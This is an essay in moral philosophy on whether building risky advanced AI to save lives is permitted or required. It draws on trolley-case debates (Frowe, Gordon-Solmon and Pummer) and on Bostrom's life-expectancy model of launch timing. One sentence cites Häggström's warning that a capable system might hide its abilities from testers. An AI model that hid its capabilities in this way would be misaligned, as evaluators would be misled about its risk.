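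## If a risky rescue is permitted, is it also required?

If a company showed that its advanced AI would save so many people, at so little risk to anyone else, that building it was permissible, premise 5 would require the company to build it. But you may give a kidney to a stranger, and you don't have to. The burden of the operation on you can explain why. It is less obvious that a rescue can be optional when it places almost no burden on the rescuer and the only objection is that someone else may get hurt.

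Most non-consequentialists think a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one, but is not required to. Helen Frowe, a philosopher at Stockholm University, thinks the bystander is required to turn it. Her argument concerns trolleys, not AI, but it is the best support available for premise 5.

### Why Frowe thinks we must turn the trolley

Frowe (2018), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, defends what she calls the Requirement Thesis. When we have a lesser-evil justification for harming someone in order to help others, she argues, we ordinarily have to act on it. She regards such cases as rescues. We must rescue people unless doing so would cost us too much or violate somebody's rights, and if neither is true we must do it even though an innocent person will suffer. Her argument about the trolley has three premises:

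- We must minimise harm to others when we can do so without violating anyone's rights and without bearing an unreasonable cost.
- The bystander would minimise harm by turning the trolley, and would violate nobody's rights.
- Turning the trolley would not impose an unreasonable cost on her.

It follows that the bystander must turn the trolley. Frowe uses "violating" a right to mean infringing it wrongly. She can therefore accept that the bystander infringes the right of the man on the other track not to be killed, but in her view the bystander does not violate that right, because saving five lives justifies turning the trolley.

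The argument is hard to resist because we took the man's death into account when we decided that the bystander may turn the trolley. If his death wasn't a good enough reason to forbid her from saving the five, how could it be a good enough reason for her to let them die? By the same reasoning, an executive who tells the public that the danger of his AI is small enough to justify building it would not be able to cite that danger as his excuse for giving up the project.

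### The rights of the man on the track

One way to resist Frowe's argument is to deny that the bystander may turn the trolley. Thomson thought in 1985 that he may, but by 2008 she had changed her mind. She imagined that the bystander could also turn the trolley onto himself. Nobody thinks he has to die for the five, and Thomson reasoned that if he would not sacrifice himself, he may not sacrifice a stranger. If she is right, turning the trolley violates the rights of the man it kills, and Frowe's argument fails.

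FitzPatrick (2023), in *Shunted trolleys and other diversions*, argues that Thomson should have kept her earlier view. He thinks reasonable norms for sharing the risk of death in public places can explain why the bystander may act. Such a norm is appealing because people who walk beside railways do not know which track they will be near when a trolley runs away, so each of them is safer if bystanders send it where it will kill fewest.

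This dispute is about whether the rescue is permissible at all. A critic of AI who agrees with Thomson should use her argument against premise 4. Someone who already accepts that a company may build advanced AI can't use her argument to show that the company may also decline to build it.

### The cost of becoming a killer

Alec Walen and David Wasserman offered a different objection in 2012. If the bystander turns the trolley, she becomes a killer, and they think it is unreasonable to force that on anyone. Killing someone, even with good reason, could trouble her for the rest of her life.

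But we do expect people to accept distress to save lives. If a woman could pull five people out of a burning car, but would have nightmares for years about what she saw inside, most of us would think she ought to do it. If turning the trolley would give her the same nightmares, it is hard to see why they would excuse her from turning it. Perhaps the burden is having killed someone, rather than the distress. But if the killing was justified, that burden seems small compared with five lives. Kerah Gordon-Solmon and Theron Pummer, who reject Frowe's conclusion, agree with her on this point.

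The objection is weaker still in the case of AI. An engineer may not want to help build something that could kill people. But we are assuming the danger is small enough that building it is permissible, so the chance that she will become a killer is also small. She would also share responsibility for any deaths with thousands of colleagues. A company has no conscience to burden, though the people who run it do.

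### Must we prevent harm whenever we may?

The remaining objection is to Frowe's principle that we must minimise harm unless rights or costs justify not doing so. Graham (2023), in *Must we turn the trolley?*, argues that this principle is false and adds Frances Kamm's argument that the bystander may leave the trolley alone. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer (2022), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications*, show how the principle could fail, starting from a point Frowe concedes.

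Frowe accepts that the reasons to save the five and the reasons not to kill the one could be equally strong, in which case the bystander may do either. This would already be an exception to the principle, since she need not minimise harm even though she could do so without violating rights or bearing an unreasonable burden.

Frowe could reply that such ties hardly ever happen. If saving five lives exactly balanced killing the man, then also saving a sixth person's leg would tip the balance, and the bystander would have to act. Her opponents believe that turning the trolley is optional whether it saves five people, six or seven, but an exact tie can hold at only one of those numbers.

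Gordon-Solmon and Pummer therefore restate her principle. They say Frowe really believes that we must minimise harm when the moral reasons to do so outweigh the moral reasons not to, and the cost to us is not unreasonable. They accept this version. But it leads to Frowe's conclusion only if one set of reasons must outweigh the other unless the two are exactly equal. Frowe assumes this without arguing for it, and they think it is false.

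### Rough balance

If two law firms offer you jobs that are identical except that one pays slightly more, you have more reason to take the better-paid job. Choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy can be harder, because law pays better and is more secure, while philosophy is more interesting and gives you more freedom. If you were torn between them, you would probably still be torn after the law firm raised its offer a little.

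That could not happen if your reasons for the two careers had been exactly equal, because any improvement to either career would have settled the matter. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer call reasons like yours roughly balanced, meaning that neither side outweighs the other but they are not equal. Some philosophers explain this by saying we cannot compare the two options, and others by saying there is no fact about which is better. Ruth Chang thinks the options are "on a par", a way of being comparable that differs from being better, worse or equal. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer's argument works on any of these views.

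They think the trolley choice is more like choosing between law and philosophy than choosing between two law firms. It would be strange if the reason not to kill one man weighed exactly as much as the reason to save some particular number of lives, so that saving one more would always decide what to do. If the two reasons are roughly balanced, the bystander may turn the trolley or leave it alone, whether turning it would save five people or six.

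Someone might object on Frowe's behalf that the two careers offer different kinds of good, while the trolley threatens human lives on both tracks. If only lives mattered, five would outweigh one, but Thomson's surgeon would also be permitted to kill the healthy young man for his organs. Anyone who thinks he may not do so already believes that the right not to be killed matters in a way we cannot measure just by adding up deaths, so the two options in the trolley case could be roughly balanced.

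A more troubling objection is that if a bystander may either turn the trolley or leave it alone, she may apparently choose on a whim. She could let five people die because she could not be bothered to raise her arm. But we can condemn her laziness without holding that she was obliged to kill. *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options* (Gordon-Solmon 2023) develops three accounts of why she may leave the trolley alone. One appeals to parity, which is Chang's version of rough balance, and another to prerogatives, which are permissions to do something other than what would be best overall. The third helps answer the objection. On this account, leaving the trolley alone could be a permissible moral mistake, meaning an act that we morally should not do but that is not wrong.

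Frowe still defends the duty. Her book on the ethics of rescue, *Help!* (Frowe 2026), includes a chapter called "The Duty to Enact Lesser-Evil Rescues". She rejects the common view that we may refuse some rescues because we have a prerogative to care more about our own interests than other people's. She argues that the duty is limited instead by limits on our duty to use ourselves as a means to help others. That would make it harder to defend the bystander by appealing to a prerogative, but rough balance does not depend on one.

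Gordon-Solmon and Pummer claim only that their view is at least as plausible as Frowe's, and that her 2018 article contains no argument against it. This defeats premise 5 as a general rule, because it shows that "we may" does not by itself imply "we must". But they also accept the restated principle, so they agree with Frowe that a rescue becomes required once it would save enough people.

### How many lives are enough?

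They suggest this might mean that the bystander may not turn the trolley if doing so would save only one person, may turn it or leave it alone if it would save between three and eighteen, and must turn it if it would save a hundred.

More lives must be at stake to permit or require infringing a stronger right. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer think the right not to be killed as a means is stronger than the right not to be killed as a side effect. Suppose the bystander could stop the trolley only by pushing the man in front of it. They suppose that she may push him to save a hundred people, but not fewer. She would not have to push him to save 150, but she would have to do so to save 500.

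They then offer a simple model. Let N be the smallest number of lives that makes it permissible to infringe one person's right. Infringing it becomes compulsory only when doing so would save more than M times N people, where M is greater than 1. Suppose, as they do, that M is 5. If N is 3 for turning the trolley, the bystander has a choice when she would save between 3 and 15 people, and must act when she would save 16 or more. If N is 100 for pushing the man, she has a choice between 100 and 500.

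So the stronger the right, the wider the range in which the rescuer has a choice. The numbers come from intuition. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer give the upper limit for the trolley as 18 in one passage and 15 in another, and few people would claim to know which is closer to the truth. The model also doesn't explain why M should be the same for every right. It is mainly useful for separating two questions that Frowe treats as one: how much good justifies harming someone (N), and how much more good it takes before we have to (M). On Frowe's view, M is 1 or so close to 1 that it makes almost no difference.

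### From trolleys to risks

To use the model for AI, we have to decide how to count a risk of killing people.

The standard theory of decision under uncertainty requires us to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A rescue is then optional only if it ties exactly with another option for the highest expected value. In *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, Lazar and Graham (2019) argue that this theory doesn't suit non-consequentialists. They think a normally wrongful act that is justified as the lesser evil is often permissible but not required. They conclude that non-consequentialists need a more innovative way to judge risky acts.

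Fried (2012), in *What does matter*, is more pessimistic. She points out that, outside crime, nearly all the harm we do to others comes from socially useful conduct that puts unidentified people at some risk, and she thinks trolley principles can't tell us when such conduct is acceptable.

A rough compromise is to multiply deaths by their probability, as the standard theory does, but keep the model's two thresholds. If an ambulance service can expect to save 2,000 patients for every pedestrian it kills, that ratio is far above the threshold of 15 to one, so its drivers must hurry. This does not answer Fried in general, but it shows that the thresholds need not lead to absurd results for ordinary risks.

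### The model applied to AI

Gordon-Solmon and Pummer do not discuss AI, and the following calculation takes only its model from them. Suppose advanced AI would prevent every death from the moment it arrived. If it arrived a year sooner, it would save the 62 million people who would otherwise die that year. Suppose also that bringing it forward would add some risk of killing all eight billion people alive.

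With N at 3, hurrying is permitted only if it would save at least three people for each expected death. If it would save 62 million people, it may cause at most about 20.7 million expected deaths, which is 0.26 per cent of eight billion people. So a company may hurry if doing so adds no more than about 0.26 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. With M at 5, hurrying is required only if it would save more than 15 people for each expected death, which means fewer than about 4.1 million expected deaths, or an added risk below about 0.05 percentage points. Between the two figures, the company may hurry or wait.

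A consequentialist who simply counted lives would say that the company must hurry if the added risk is below 0.78 per cent and must wait if it is above. Frowe's view also sets a single threshold, which depends on N. If N is 3, a company whose haste added 0.25 per cent would have to hurry, and one whose haste added 0.27 per cent would be forbidden to hurry.

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

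| Assumption | Hurrying is permissible up to | Hurrying is compulsory below |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives one year sooner and ends all deaths | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| One in ten chance that it ends half of all deaths | 0.013% | 0.003% |
| AI arrives ten years sooner | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| AI arrives thirty years sooner | 7.8% | 1.6% |
| Each person saved gains 10 years, each person killed loses 40 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
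| Each person saved gains 1,000 years, each person killed loses 40 | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| A risk of killing counts for a tenth of the expected deaths | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Permissible only if it saves 100 lives per expected death | 0.008% | 0.002% |

If not building now would delay AI by thirty years rather than one, 1.86 billion people would die during the delay at today's death rate, assuming that neither ordinary medicine nor narrow AI would save any of them. The percentages in the table are the extra risk from building sooner, which is the risk of building now minus the risk of building in thirty years. This subtraction matters more with a longer delay, because people could learn a great deal about making AI safe in thirty years. If the risk fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, hurrying would add 9 percentage points, which is too much even for the thirty-year row. If AI became no safer in that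 time, hurrying would add no risk and would be compulsory under the model.

The limits change if we count years of life instead of lives. Most people who die in a given year are old, whereas an AI catastrophe would also kill children. If medicine merely postponed each death by ten years, and the average victim of a catastrophe lost forty, each person saved would gain a quarter of what each victim lost, and both limits would fall to a quarter. An advocate who expects AI to end ageing will say that each person saved would gain far more than ten years. If the gain were 1,000 years, the limits would be 25 times as high as in the first row. But the 1,000-year row assumes that the victims would otherwise have lived only another forty years. If they too would have received the cure a year later, most of them would also lose 1,000 years, and the limits would return to roughly where they started.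 Counting years also implies that killing an old person is less bad than killing a young one. Many people who would save a child before a man of ninety would still say that his right not to be killed is as strong as the child's.

**Risks that count for less than killing.** Some people think that exposing someone to a small chance of death is less serious than the expected number of deaths suggests. If it counts for a tenth as much, the limits rise tenfold. The best reason for this discount is that each person has only a tiny complaint, like the pedestrians who share a town with an ambulance. But that reason weakens as the risk grows, and at the new limit of 2.6 per cent, everyone alive would face a one in 39 chance of being killed, which is more than a tiny complaint. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless argue instead that imposing a risk is itself a kind of harm, and that innocent people have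 a right against it, though other considerations can defeat that right. On their view, hurrying would wrong people unless it was justified, even if no catastrophe followed, and the limits should be lower than in the first row.

Gordon-Solmon and Pummer set N at 3 for a bystander who diverts a moving trolley. Advanced AI would instead be a new threat, like the fumes from Thomson's pump. Thomson thought it wrong to use the pump to save five people, so N must be more than 5 in such cases. The last row uses 100, the figure for pushing a man in front of a trolley. This may be too high, because the death the pump causes would be a side effect, as would the deaths an AI might cause. At 100, hurrying would be impermissible if it added a risk greater than about one in 13,000.

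The second row assumes that advanced AI would have a one in ten chance of ending half of all deaths, while every other row assumes that it would certainly end all deaths immediately. This change cuts both limits to a twentieth of what they would otherwise be. The limits would be lower still if the treatments needed years of clinical trials, unless delaying AI would delay the treatments by just as long.

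### What the estimates of risk imply

If the 5 per cent risk that the median researcher gave in the AI Impacts survey came entirely from building now instead of later, hurrying would be permissible in the thirty-year row and in the row where AI gives people 1,000 more years, but it would not be compulsory in any row. For the forecasters who put the chance of extinction at about 0.4 per cent, building now would be compulsory under the model if they believed it would bring cures ten years closer.

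So the model does not protect everyone who would rather not build. Rough balance gives a company a choice only if the added risk falls within a range whose upper limit is M times its lower limit, or five times if M is 5. Informed people's estimates of the risk differ by far more than that, so some will think building is forbidden, others will think it is compulsory, and relatively few will think it is optional. A larger M would widen the range. If M were 20, hurrying by one year would be compulsory only if the added risk were below about 0.013 per cent. But the value of M was only an illustration, and the trolley case gives little guidance on how large M should be when a rescue might kill everyone.

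The model starts from the number of lives that must be saved to justify killing one man. It also assumes that killing eight billion people would require saving eight billion times as many. If the death of everyone is worse than eight billion separate deaths, perhaps because it would also prevent future generations from living, then every limit in the table is too permissive.

### When may a company stop waiting?

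Companies usually choose between building now and waiting a little longer, rather than between building now and never building, and the model can be applied to that choice too. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would carry a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe if a company built it today, and that each year of further safety work would remove a fifth of the remaining risk. The first year of waiting would lower the risk by one percentage point, the second by 0.8 and the third by 0.64. Each year of waiting would also mean 62 million more deaths.

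Someone who counted only lives would wait two years and then build, because a third year of waiting would lower the risk by less than 0.78 points. With N at 3 and M at 5, the company must wait seven years, when a further year would lower the risk by about 0.21 points. It may then build or keep waiting until 14 years have passed, when a further year would lower the risk by only about 0.04 points and it must build. On Frowe's view, with the same N, the company would have to wait seven years and then build at once.

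These dates depend entirely on invented numbers, and nobody knows how quickly safety work reduces the risk. But the example shows what the dispute about premise 5 means in practice. Frowe and her critics can agree that a company has to wait while waiting makes people much safer, and that at some point the gains become too small to justify further deaths from disease. They disagree about the period in between, when the critics think a company that keeps waiting wrongs nobody.

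A company that builds during that period may not build however it likes. A bystander who may turn the trolley or leave it alone still may not turn it onto a track where it will kill two people if she could as easily turn it onto a track where it will kill one. Frowe's book has a chapter on the duty to minimise harm when saving people, and someone can accept such a duty while rejecting her view that lesser-evil rescues are compulsory. If a company could build an equally useful AI more safely at little extra cost, it would have to do so, even if it had been free not to build anything.

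## Does it matter that the people put at risk are also those who might be saved?

In the trolley case, the man on the side track gains nothing when the bystander saves the five. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer's thresholds, which set how many lives a rescuer must save before she may kill one person, are meant for victims like him. Advanced AI, however, could kill or save nearly everyone alive. A woman of fifty with early heart disease could die in an AI catastrophe, but AI could also cure her, so whoever builds it endangers her partly for her own sake.

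An operation that might kill a patient can be justified if it improves her own prospects, even if it saves no one else. If building AI is similar, premise 4, which permits endangering people while building it, becomes much easier to defend. But this defense requires that AI improve each person's prospects, and that prospects be the right basis for judging the risk.

### Judging a risk before and after the event

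In *Contractualism and Social Risk*, Johann Frick (2015) argues, as Aaron James does, that contractualists should judge a risky act ex ante, by the prospects each person has when we act. He imagines that a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, and that we can produce only one of two vaccines. The first is certain to save every child but will leave each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a one in 1,000 chance of getting no protection and dying. A parent could reasonably choose the second vaccine for her own child. Frick thinks we may therefore give it to all the children, although about 1,000 will probably die.

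The objection is that we should judge ex post, by what finally happens to each child. About 1,000 children who could have lived with a limp will die, and the others will gain the use of a leg. Nobody would let one child die to spare another child a limp. As with the factory workers, we know that some will die but not which ones. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue that if we know what we would choose with full information, we should choose it now. With full information, we would know which children the second vaccine would fail, and we would produce the first.

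Frick rejects some gambles that are in everyone's interest beforehand, because he requires that we be able to justify each step of a plan to each person when we take it. Suppose researchers could develop a vaccine only through fatal experiments on a few people chosen by lottery. Everyone might be safer with the lottery than without it. But once the researchers had drawn the names, they would have to kill people who no longer had anything to gain, and they could not justify this to those people.

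The ex post objection is weaker against developing AI than against the second vaccine. That vaccine almost certainly leaves some children dead to save the others' legs. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would have gained at the others' expense, and if AI went well, perhaps nobody would lose. The objection would still apply to smaller accidents, to a disaster that spared the people who caused it, and to a success that helped some people much more than others.

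### A patient who will die anyway

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it to heart surgery instead. A man playing roulette will be fine if he puts the gun down, whereas a patient with severe heart disease is in danger whatever he does. Whether and when the patient should have surgery depends on how he feels about risk, how much he cares about the distant future, whether a better surgeon will soon be available, and how much better his life would be afterwards.

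The paper adopts a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by how they affect people who exist now or will exist in any case. In practice it counts only people alive today. Bostrom leaves the effects on people who will exist only if humanity survives for later work, and he sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation.

### When a launch raises life expectancy

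The simplest version compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies at once. Four quantities matter:

- *m0* is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence;
- *m1* is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch;
- *q0* is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence;
- *q1* is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

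If the chance of dying stays the same every year, life expectancy is one divided by that chance. Someone with a one in 40 chance of dying each year can expect to live another 40 years. Without a launch, a person can therefore expect q0/m0 years, adjusted for quality. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, she can expect (1 − x) × q1/m1. The second quantity is larger than the first whenever

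x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0).

Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. He gets this by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. He assumes that after a successful launch everyone would keep the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If quality of life stayed the same, a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. He also considers a much smaller benefit, 60 years left instead of 40, which lowers the limit to 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

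| Years left without AI and with it | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 40 and 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The arithmetic is correct. At a risk of 97 per cent, a person has a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years, which averages 42 years, more than the 40 she could expect without a launch. But she will also almost certainly die on the day of the launch. When a reader objected to the 97 per cent figure in the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that the rule shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy up to that level of risk, and that calling the risk acceptable would be highly misleading.

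The same reader pointed out that a very different policy would produce the same average. Suppose someone could give 3 per cent of humanity, chosen at random, another 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97 per cent. Everyone's life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, yet almost everyone would think it an atrocity. Bostrom answered that killing people may be different from allowing technology to progress, and that the lottery would lead to radically unequal outcomes even though everyone started with the same chance.

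Frick's test supports this reply, because after the draw somebody would have to kill people who had nothing to gain, and launching an AI that might kill everyone involves no such step. But the reader also argued that anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should prefer the lottery to the launch, because 3 per cent of us would survive and could start again. If the lottery is an atrocity and the launch is worse, it is hard to recommend the launch on the ground that it raises life expectancy.

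### Waiting for a safer system

A patient can postpone an operation until surgeons have a safer method. As in the example of the company that has to decide when to stop waiting, Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. It is worth waiting until the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r),

where r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, this comes to about 19 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, we would wait eight months. Starting from 50 per cent, we would wait 9.4 years, and starting from 5 per cent, we would launch immediately.

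It does not follow that we should wait longer when safety work is slow. If it removed only 1 per cent of the risk each year, waiting would achieve so little that we should launch immediately even at a risk of 50 per cent. If there were no progress at all, the same would be true at 95 per cent. (The formula gives about 31 years for slow progress and a starting risk of 95 per cent, where the paper's table has 14.3, apparently copied from the neighbouring cell.)

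Bostrom next discounts the future, which means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. At 3 per cent a year, most of the 1,400 years count for very little, so there is less reason to hurry. If life is better after the launch, there is more reason to hurry. Risk aversion is a reason for caution, because most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled the rest of their life or ended it. This table shows how long Bostrom finds it best to wait as he adds these assumptions in turn.

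| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20%, falls by a tenth each year | Risk starts at 50%, falls by a tenth each year | Risk starts at 50%, falls by a hundredth each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait |
| Add a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| Add a life twice as good after the launch | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait |
| Add risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

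The risk aversion in the last row is mild. Bostrom uses a standard curve on which the value of a life grows more slowly than its length, with a steepness typical in health economics. On this curve, a life that is twice as long is worth roughly 1.67 times as much, so someone with these preferences would bet the rest of her life on doubling it if her chance of winning were better than 60 per cent. Applying this curve to the choice between launching now and never launching lowers the limit only from 97 to 93 per cent. But if she would take that bet only with at least a 93 per cent chance of winning, which hardly seems timid, her limit would be about 30 per cent. So the very high limits depend on people being more willing to gamble with their lives than many of us are.

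The waiting times depend even more on a simplification about death rates. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year. The actual rate is about 0.78 per cent, since 62 million of the world's eight billion people die each year. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so his model has more than three times as many people dying in the first year of a delay as actually would. If we put the actual rate into his formula, we should wait until the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent instead of 19, and the wait from a starting risk of 20 per cent grows from eight months to about 11 years. The right answer is somewhat shorter than 11 years, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is much closer to 11 years than to eight months.

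Bostrom prefers to pause only once the system is finished, because he expects researchers to learn fastest when they can study it. He assumes that safety work would then remove risk at 70 per cent a year for the first few months and 25 per cent for the following year, before slowing to 5 per cent and eventually 2 per cent. If AI is five years away, its risk is 50 per cent now, and safety work removes 5 per cent of that each year until it arrives, the best pause is 1.3 years. These rates are guesses. Häggström warns that a capable system might hide its abilities from its testers, in which case researchers would learn less from it than Bostrom hopes.

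### Old and young

A population-wide average also hides conflicts between people. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everybody's life. Someone with 10 years left would then have 30, so a launch would raise his life expectancy at any risk of death below 1 − 10/30, or 67 per cent. Someone with 60 years left would have 80, so her limit would be 1 − 60/80, or 25 per cent. Between those limits, a launch would raise his life expectancy and lower hers.

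At a risk of 40 per cent, he would expect 18 years instead of 10, a gain of eight, and she would expect 48 instead of 60, a loss of 12. A contractualist who judges ex ante would compare their complaints and find hers stronger. The surgery comparison has failed by this point, since she would be like a patient whose doctor operated on her, against her interests, because another patient needed the operation.

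If AI would give everyone 1,400 years, his limit is 99 per cent and hers is 96 per cent, so they would agree at almost any level of risk if the only choice were between launching now and never. But they would disagree about when to launch. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, then by Bostrom's formula he should wait about four months and she should wait nearly 13 years, by which time he would probably be dead.

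Bostrom recognises this conflict. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose from a launch, and the old and the sick cannot wait for better odds. He argues that if we give priority to people who are worse off, as many accounts of fair public policy do, we should launch sooner than we would if we went by averages alone. In the example, if we count the older man's years twice, his gain of 8 years becomes 16 and outweighs her loss of 12.

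Bostrom thinks this argument also holds for poor countries. Their people are younger on average, but he argues that their shorter lives more than cancel this out. Life expectancy at birth can be over 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. The gap in average remaining years is smaller, but people in the poorest countries still have fewer.

A more serious problem with including the poor is that, as Amodei admits, cures might not reach them. Any risk from a launch would lower the life expectancy of someone who would never receive the treatments. On the 1,400-year assumption, someone with a one in ten chance of receiving them would gain life expectancy at any risk below 77 per cent, and someone with a one in 100 chance would gain at any risk below 25 per cent. Anyone who claims that a launch is in the interest of the worst off must therefore show that the benefits would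 reach them, because they would certainly share the danger.

### The full cup

Some people will resist giving priority to the old, because the old have already had their share of life. On one version of this view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying much before 70 is a misfortune but living much beyond 70 adds little, as if a person were a cup that life can fill. This implies that we should launch AI considerably later. Success would be worth less, since it would mostly give people years they do not much need. Failure would be worse for the young, who could lose the chance of a normal life, than for the old, who would lose very little. Giving priority to the worse off would then favour the young.

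Bostrom thinks the view confuses old age with the problems that usually come with it. Very old people today are often ill, lonely and in pain, so more years like that may well have limited appeal. If AI restored people's health and their friends were still alive, it is hard to see why their years should stop mattering at 70. He also cites a study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. Relatives and others who answered for them underestimated how much they wanted to live.

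This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that years after 70 are worthless, but it does not answer a weaker view. Someone can think that a healthy year at 300 is worth having and still think it matters more that a child of ten reaches 70 than that a man of 70 reaches 1,400. That only requires some risk aversion about length of life, which Bostrom himself thinks most people have. The hospital patients wanted to stay alive, but the researchers did not ask them what chance of killing their grandchildren they would accept in return.

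### What people want besides more years

Readers of the paper objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. People also want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom had already considered families. A grandmother might want to delay AI for her grandchildren's sake, but a young man might want to hurry it for his grandmother's, and Bostrom expects these preferences to roughly cancel out.

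Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, replies that this still covers only people alive today and leaves out future generations, whom he also cares about. He also doubts that it describes what ordinary people want. If you asked them what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he thinks most would not accept even 1 per cent and would dismiss the question as absurd. That is a guess, and some people say they want very long lives. But an argument that appeals to what is good for each of us has to account for the many people who would turn the offer down. Häggström adds that nobody has asked for their consent.

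He also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way out, because a writer who recommends haste "from a person-affecting perspective" can later say he never endorsed that perspective. In the online discussion, Bostrom did say that it was not the view he would endorse all things considered, but one part of a more plausible view that he thought worth studying separately. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change or managing nuclear waste, so in practice they are closer to a person-affecting view than to one that counts all possible future people equally.

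That may be true, but his critics reasonably replied that people can care less about future people and still care whether there are any. A voter who prefers a new hospital to safer nuclear waste storage would still be horrified to learn that her generation would be the last.

One commenter suggested testing how much this matters by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the selfish choice is to launch after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19 per cent. People willing to give up a tenth of their expected years could wait almost 20 years, by which time the risk is about 6 per cent. That much concern for the future is well short of what most moral theories ask, but it removes two-thirds of the risk that remains under the selfish choice.

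Other readers objected that the model treats death as the worst outcome. If the people who controlled a powerful AI used it to enslave everyone else, many might wish they had died. The rule leaves out this possibility because it assigns a positive quality to life after a successful launch. If we include a fate that is as bad as the good outcome is good, and lasts as long, a one-percentage-point risk of that fate counts about twice as much as a one-point risk of death.

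Readers also complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely it is that people could live much longer without superintelligence, although he agrees that this would be a reason to wait. Asked about cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope of reviving them later, he said that medicine for ageing had advanced slowly and that few people would accept cryonics. These are reasonable judgments, but the model needs an estimate of that likelihood as much as one of the speed of safety work.

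### Future generations

In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued almost the opposite of his 2026 conclusion. If humanity survives, it could spread through space and last for billions of years, with an enormous number of future people. Someone who gives their lives full weight should care much more about whether that future happens than about when it starts. Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The acceptable delay fell to a few years mostly because the 2026 argument counts only people alive today, not because of any known fact about AI.

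Derek Parfit famously argued for counting people who do not yet exist. He compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the second would also end human history when it might have barely begun. Defenders of the person-affecting view reply that nobody suffers from never having existed. They can still regard extinction as terrible because it would kill eight billion people, but they think the second war is worse than the first only because it kills the last 1 per cent.

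The argument in *Astronomical Waste* also depends on the future being long. *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a persistently high risk of extinction makes the future less valuable. If humanity had a one in five chance of dying out every century, we could expect it to last about five more centuries, and preventing one catastrophe would save only the few centuries before the next. Preventing one is overwhelmingly important only if the risk later falls to almost nothing. Advanced AI might bring that about by protecting us from other dangers, which would be a reason to build it eventually, and to build it very carefully.

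In a 2021 model that Bostrom cites, Binder asked when to launch AI if all that matters is that humanity survives. Each year of waiting makes the AI safer but exposes humanity to a background risk of extinction from other causes. We should launch once another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch by no more, proportionally, than that year's background risk. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and safety work removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, we should launch when the AI risk has fallen to about 1 per cent.

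Binder's rule has nearly the same form as Bostrom's. The main difference is that Binder counts the danger of waiting as the chance that humanity will die out, while Bostrom counts it as the chance that you will die. The table uses the same assumption about safety work in every row.

| The danger of waiting | Yearly rate | Launch when AI risk falls to | Wait, if AI risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
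| Individual death, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| Individual death, at today's actual rate | 0.78% | 6% | 11 years |
| Human extinction, at Binder's rate | 0.1% | 1% | 29 years |

Nobody knows the rate of background risk. If it were 1 per cent a year, we should launch once the risk from AI was down to about 9 per cent. But even someone who cares only about humanity's survival should not wait forever, because a steady background risk would eventually destroy us. Binder also concludes that governments and companies that care mainly about their own survival would accept a higher AI risk than is best for humanity. A new safety technique that reduced the risk from 12 per cent to 8 might lead such a government to launch when it would otherwise have waited.

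*The AI Dilemma*, a post about a 2024 paper by the economist Charles Jones, describes the paper's simplest case. An AI makes the economy grow unusually fast but carries some risk of extinction every year, and we have to decide how long to run it before switching it off for good. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, running it for 40 years would mean a one in three chance of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary of the paper, the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If the AI also reduces death rates, people should accept a much greater total risk. This makes sense because a third car is worth much less than the first, but an extra year of life is worth at least as much to a rich person as to a poor one.

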